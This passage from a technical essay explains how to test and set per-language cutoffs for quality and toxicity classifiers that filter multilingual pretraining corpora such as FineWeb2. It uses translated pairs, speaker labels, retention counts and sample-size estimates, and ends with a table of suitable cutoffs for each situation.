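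The new negative examples improved results on the usual measures. With the multilingual classifier, they raised the INCLUDE score from 42.2% to 45.8% for French and from 38.9% to 40.0% for Spanish. Losing school notices would hardly affect INCLUDE scores, however, because knowing how one school spends its year doesn't help answer questions about a whole region. Millions of such pages together could still teach a model how schools in France deal with parents, which encyclopedias rarely describe.

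The same preference could affect which views survive. Governments, universities and large newspapers produce much of the formal, well-organised text that these classifiers score highly. People who disagree with them may write mainly in forums and comments, in which case a page's score would partly depend on who wrote it. The French examples don't show whether this happens, but a developer could test it by comparing how often texts on opposing sides of an issue pass the filter, when they are in the same language and written to a similar standard.

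Developers could also reserve part of each language's quota for pages the classifier rejected. Instead of keeping the top 10%, they might keep the top 8% and fill the remaining 2% at random from everything below. Each rejected page would then have about a 1 in 46 chance of staying, whatever its dialect or subject. The reserve would have to stay small because some of these pages would be junk. Rejected groups would still have less than their original share, but a subject the classifier always marks down would no longer disappear completely, as long as enough people had written about it.

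## Testing a cutoff before it is applied

Once a developer has scored a corpus, trying another cutoff only means counting the pages again. Mistakes are harder to fix after a model has trained on the remaining text, so a cutoff is worth testing with translated pages, speakers' judgements and simple counts before the developer discards any pages.

### Decide what should be equal

Before looking at any results, the developer should write down what the cutoff is meant to keep equal across languages. Otherwise, they may be tempted to pick whichever measure makes the chosen cutoff look fair. For a quality filter, a sensible aim is that pages just above the cutoff are equally likely to be good in every language. For a toxicity filter, the aim might be that every language loses the same small share of its harmless pages.

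The aim of the cutoff must be stated as a number, such as a gap of no more than 15 percentage points between any language and English. The aim fails at this stage if no result could show that it was missed, or if its requirements conflict. For example, a filter can't produce both equal retention rates and equally clean text when some languages have more harmful text than others.

### Score translated pairs

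The developer estimates the score offset between English and language L by scoring documents that exist in both languages and averaging the differences between the two versions' scores. An average clearly different from zero rules out a global cutoff on the raw scores.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, ran this kind of test on eight models that grade chatbot answers, using professional translations of the same material in 23 languages. On the safety questions, one grader ranked the better answer above the worse one in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs, so it looked reliable in both languages. But with a global cutoff, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. The gap may be larger or smaller for web pages, but the test shows that checking rankings alone can miss a large difference in acceptance rates.

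The direction of a language's score offset is hard to guess. Zhou and colleagues found that languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores, whereas Sabolčec and colleagues' quality classifier gave lower scores to languages outside its training data. Developers therefore have to measure the offset for the classifier they use.

A small number of translated pairs is enough to detect an offset between languages. *From One to Many* (2024) translated 50 toxic sentences and scored both versions with Perspective API. The Portuguese version scored higher than the English one in 34 cases. If each language were equally likely to score higher, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.5% of the time.

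Correcting an offset takes more pairs. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 on a five-point scale, the developer can estimate the average offset to within about 0.23 points from 50 pairs and 0.10 points from 256. The developer should also check the pairs near the cutoff separately, choosing them by human rating because choosing by classifier score would select for chance errors in that score.

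### What translated pairs miss

Translation tends to smooth a text, and this can raise its score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, gave GPT-4o 200 pairs of texts in each of 30 languages. A person had written one text in each pair, and the other had been machine-translated into another language and back. The model showed little bias towards the machine-translated text in high-resource languages but much more in low-resource ones.

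Educational scores also depend on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), rewriting web pages to sound like Wikipedia raised their FineWeb-Edu scores in all 26 subject areas. A translator who turns a clumsy forum post into tidy prose could also raise its score.

If translation raises scores, it hides part of a negative offset. Translating in both directions can separate the two effects. Let d be the true offset and e the amount that translation adds to a score. The average score in L minus the average score in English is then

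d + e for English originals translated into L

d − e for L originals translated into English.

Suppose Swahili translations score 0.3 lower than their English originals, while Swahili originals score 0.9 lower than their English translations. The offset between the languages is the average of −0.3 and −0.9, or −0.6, and translation adds 0.3 to a text's score. This assumes translation adds the same amount in both directions, which is doubtful if the translator handles one language much better than the other.

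Documents translated from English also don't test how the classifier scores content specific to another culture. A translated page about fractions can show whether the classifier works in Swahili, but not how it scores a page about a land dispute in Tanzania.

Similarly, a language model's score on a translated benchmark may add little to predictions of its score on a native one. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared translated versions of MMLU with six benchmarks created in Nordic and Baltic languages, using 29 models for each pairing. It measured how well the translated score predicted the native one after accounting for a model's size and language proficiency. For Skolprov, which overlaps with a school curriculum, the translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models (95% confidence interval 3.8% to 25.3%). It added nothing significant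 for SwedishFacts, which tests knowledge specific to Sweden.

A developer can reduce this problem by adding native documents to the test set. For *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), researchers rated 50 Romanian web texts by hand and added 50 translated English texts with their original scores to align the Romanian and English scales. A hundred texts are too few to set a cutoff precisely, but this combination of native and translated texts is a good model for a larger set.

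### Ask speakers about borderline pages

Speakers of each language should then label native pages that score just above and just below the proposed cutoff, without seeing the scores. Any reasonable cutoff will keep the highest-scoring pages and remove the lowest-scoring ones, so labelling those helps less. If speakers consider 70% of the English pages just above the cutoff good but only 40% of the Swahili ones, the cutoff is too loose for Swahili or too strict for English. The margin of error on a difference like this is up to ±14 percentage points with 100 labelled pages per language, and up to ±7 with 400.

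Language models are a poor substitute for speakers of the language. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) cites a survey of 25 languages by Fu and Liu, who found that model judges' verdicts were only weakly consistent from one language to another (agreement was about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

People and models also use the rating scale differently. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, people following FineWeb-Edu's criteria gave ratings that averaged 0.77 points below a language model's. The usual gap may be smaller, because the researchers picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting. Even so, a developer should compare human labels in Swahili with human labels in English, not with a model's English scores.

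FineWeb-C, a community project, already provides some labels. Volunteers rate the educational value of FineWeb2 pages and flag pages that are malformed or in the wrong language. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb2-C* (2024), ratings from a language model work well for English but may not work for other languages. The project collected 34,571 annotations in about its first two weeks. By July 2025, according to Hugging Face's *fineweb-c*, 466 people had submitted 58,188 annotations, and the organisers were no longer actively working on the project.

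Coverage depends on who volunteered. Of the 90 language-script pairs listed with at least ten annotations, 28 have reached 1,000. In seven of those 28, one person made all the annotations, so nobody can measure agreement between raters. The same volunteer labelled all 1,000 pages in each of Bavarian, Palatine German and Middle High German, while Swahili isn't on the list.

Even a set of 1,000 labelled pages can have too few near the cutoff. If the pages are typical of the language, only about 100 rank between the 85th and 95th percentiles, the range around a top-10% cutoff. FineWeb-C is a useful start, but most developers would need to add labels near their own cutoff.

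### Count what remains and move the cutoff

The developer can now apply the cutoff without deleting anything and report the retention rate for each language, region, dialect and type of site. Web addresses roughly indicate region, and language identification separates some dialects. The developer could label site type as the Romanian project does, by recording each text's topic, such as health or politics, and its format, such as news or creative writing.

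A low retention rate for a group of pages can be correct, since a filter should remove most spam shops. It is a failure if speakers rate the group's removed pages as highly as the pages kept from other groups. Totals for a whole language can hide such failures. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API disproportionately flags African-American English, which a single retention rate for English would not show.

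Results for pages that mix languages should be reported separately, because the cutoff applied to each page depends on its language label. Zhou and colleagues set separate cutoffs that accepted half of the English texts and half of the Hindi texts, then tested Hindi content inside an English frame. A language identifier labelled 44% of these mixed texts as English, which had the lower cutoff, and the acceptance rate rose to 75%.

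The next test is to repeat the count with slightly stricter and looser cutoffs. Suppose that lowering a cutoff from 3.0 to 2.8 raises retention from 10% to 12% in Bokmål and from 2% to 6% in Nynorsk. Many Nynorsk pages would then score just below the original cutoff, so speakers should look at those before the developer decides. A result at one cutoff can also be unusual. Nogara and colleagues found a tenfold difference in German removals at a cutoff of 0.7, but the median excess across all the cutoffs they tried was about 430%.

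### Train small models where benchmarks exist

These tests don't show whether the remaining text makes a better model, so the developer trains small models on the data from each cutoff, with the same number of tokens and several random seeds. A cutoff is not justified if its advantage is no larger than the differences between seeds, or if it raises scores on translated benchmarks but lowers them on benchmarks originally written in the language.

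Few languages have suitable benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues tried 197 benchmarks across their nine test languages and kept 84. They looked for scores that rose during training, beat random guessing early, and ranked models consistently with little noise. For languages beyond the 20 largest, Sabolčec and colleagues mostly had to examine the classifier's scores instead. This tests how well the classifier ranks documents, but it can't identify the best cutoff.

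Translated benchmarks can also reward the wrong text. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) cites Wu and colleagues' survey of more than 2,000 multilingual benchmarks, in which localized benchmarks matched human judgements better than translated ones (0.68 against 0.47). It also cites Kuulmets and Fishel, who found that a translated Estonian question-answering test overestimated performance on native questions. According to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), one machine-translated Icelandic benchmark is so poor that any native speaker would notice at a glance.

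### How many documents a cutoff needs

A quantile cutoff comes from a language's own scores, so it is imprecise when there are few of them. If a developer estimates the cutoff for the top share q from n documents, the share it removes from new pages has a standard deviation of about

√(q(1 − q) / n).

For a toxicity filter that removes the top 5% of documents, the removal rate measured on a sample of 100 documents has a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100), or 2.2 percentage points. The table shows two standard deviations.

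| Documents scored | Uncertainty in the 5% removed | FineWeb2 pairs with more documents than this |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.4 points | 1,226 |
| 1,000 | ±1.4 points | 474 |
| 10,000 | ±0.4 points | 203 (10,000 or more) |

A cutoff set at the fifth-highest score among 100 pages will usually remove between 1.6% and 9.9% of new pages, a range that extends further above 5% than below it. The uncertainty concerns pages that the developer has not yet scored, such as those in the next crawl. Removing the top five of the original 100 pages takes out exactly 5% of them, but a different sample of 100 might have put the cutoff at a quite different score.

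The formula also assumes that the pages are independent, which is unlikely if they come from a few websites. If each site contributes m pages and scores from the same site have a correlation of ρ, n pages give only as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 1,000 pages, with 50 from each of 20 sites and a ρ of 0.2, that is about 93 independent pages, so the uncertainty is ±4.5 points instead of ±1.4. Many small FineWeb2 corpora come mainly from Bible sites, so their real uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows.

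An anchored cutoff avoids this problem because its precision depends on the number of anchors, not the number of web pages. A language with only 300 pages can still have a fairly precise anchored cutoff if it has 300 good translated pairs.

### When a language has too few pages

A developer without anchors can borrow from related languages. The new cutoff is a weighted average:

t(L) = w × L's own cutoff + (1 − w) × the relatives' average cutoff, where w = n / (n + k).

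Here k is the number of documents at which L's own cutoff and the borrowed one get equal weight. It should be small if cutoffs vary widely between the relatives and large if they are nearly the same. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the relatives' true top-5% cutoffs have a standard deviation of 0.2. The best k is then about 112. If a language has 100 documents, its own cutoff gets a weight of 0.47, so if that cutoff is 1.2 and its relatives average 1.7, the blended cutoff is 1.46. With 10,000 documents, its own cutoff would get a weight of 0.99.

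Statisticians often use this kind of weighting, but no published pretraining filter appears to. It may also be unclear which languages to borrow from. Ali and colleagues found that quality classifiers trained on related languages generally did better than those trained on unrelated ones. But in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, a classifier trained on other Romance languages agreed less with the French classifier than a Nordic one did, though its training examples also differed. Borrowing also carries errors from related languages into a small language's cutoff. If Gilaki borrowed mainly from Persian, a cutoff that suited Persian newspapers could remove ordinary Gilaki writing.

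A global cutoff is a simpler fallback, and Alastruey and colleagues use one for toxicity in languages without a baseline. Its precision doesn't depend on how much data each language has, but unlike a per-language cutoff, it doesn't correct for any offset in a language's scores.

The developer can also leave small languages unfiltered. FineWeb2 has 1,665 language-script pairs with fewer than 10,000 documents each. Going by the table's size bands, they contain at most about 3.5 million documents in total, less than 0.1% of the corpus. Leaving them all in would hardly affect a model's English or Russian. Any harm would fall on people who use the model in the small languages, because spam or abuse could make up much of the training text in those languages. For each of the 642 pairs with 100 documents or fewer, a speaker of the language could read every document in a day or two, which is more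 reliable than any estimated cutoff.

### A defensible cutoff for each situation

In the table, "experiment" means that researchers have trained or tested models using that kind of cutoff. "Reasoning" means that the choice follows from the arguments and measured offsets, but no published test on pretraining data appears to support it directly.

| Filter for | Scores comparable? | Anchors? | Documents in the language | Defensible cutoff | Basis |
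|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality or harm | Yes, checked near the cutoff | Yes | Any number | Global | Reasoning |
| Quality | No | Yes | Any number | Anchored | Reasoning |
| Quality | No or unknown | No | 10,000 or more | Quantile, with the share tuned by training where benchmarks exist | Experiment, mostly in about 20 large languages and against no quality filter |
| Quality | No or unknown | No | 100 to 10,000 | Loose quantile, blended with related languages | Reasoning |
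| Quality | No or unknown | No | Under 100 | None, or a speaker reads every page | Reasoning |
| Harm | No | Yes, both harmless and toxic | Any number | Anchored, with the same error rate on harmless pages | Partly experiment: Alastruey and colleagues tested a version with harmless anchors on translations, not web pages |
| Harm | No or unknown | No | 10,000 or more | Small quantile, until speakers can label a sample | Reasoning; Apertus removes 5%, but no experiment isolates the effect |
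| Harm | No or unknown | No | Under 10,000 | No automatic removal by score; speakers check the highest-scoring pages | Reasoning |
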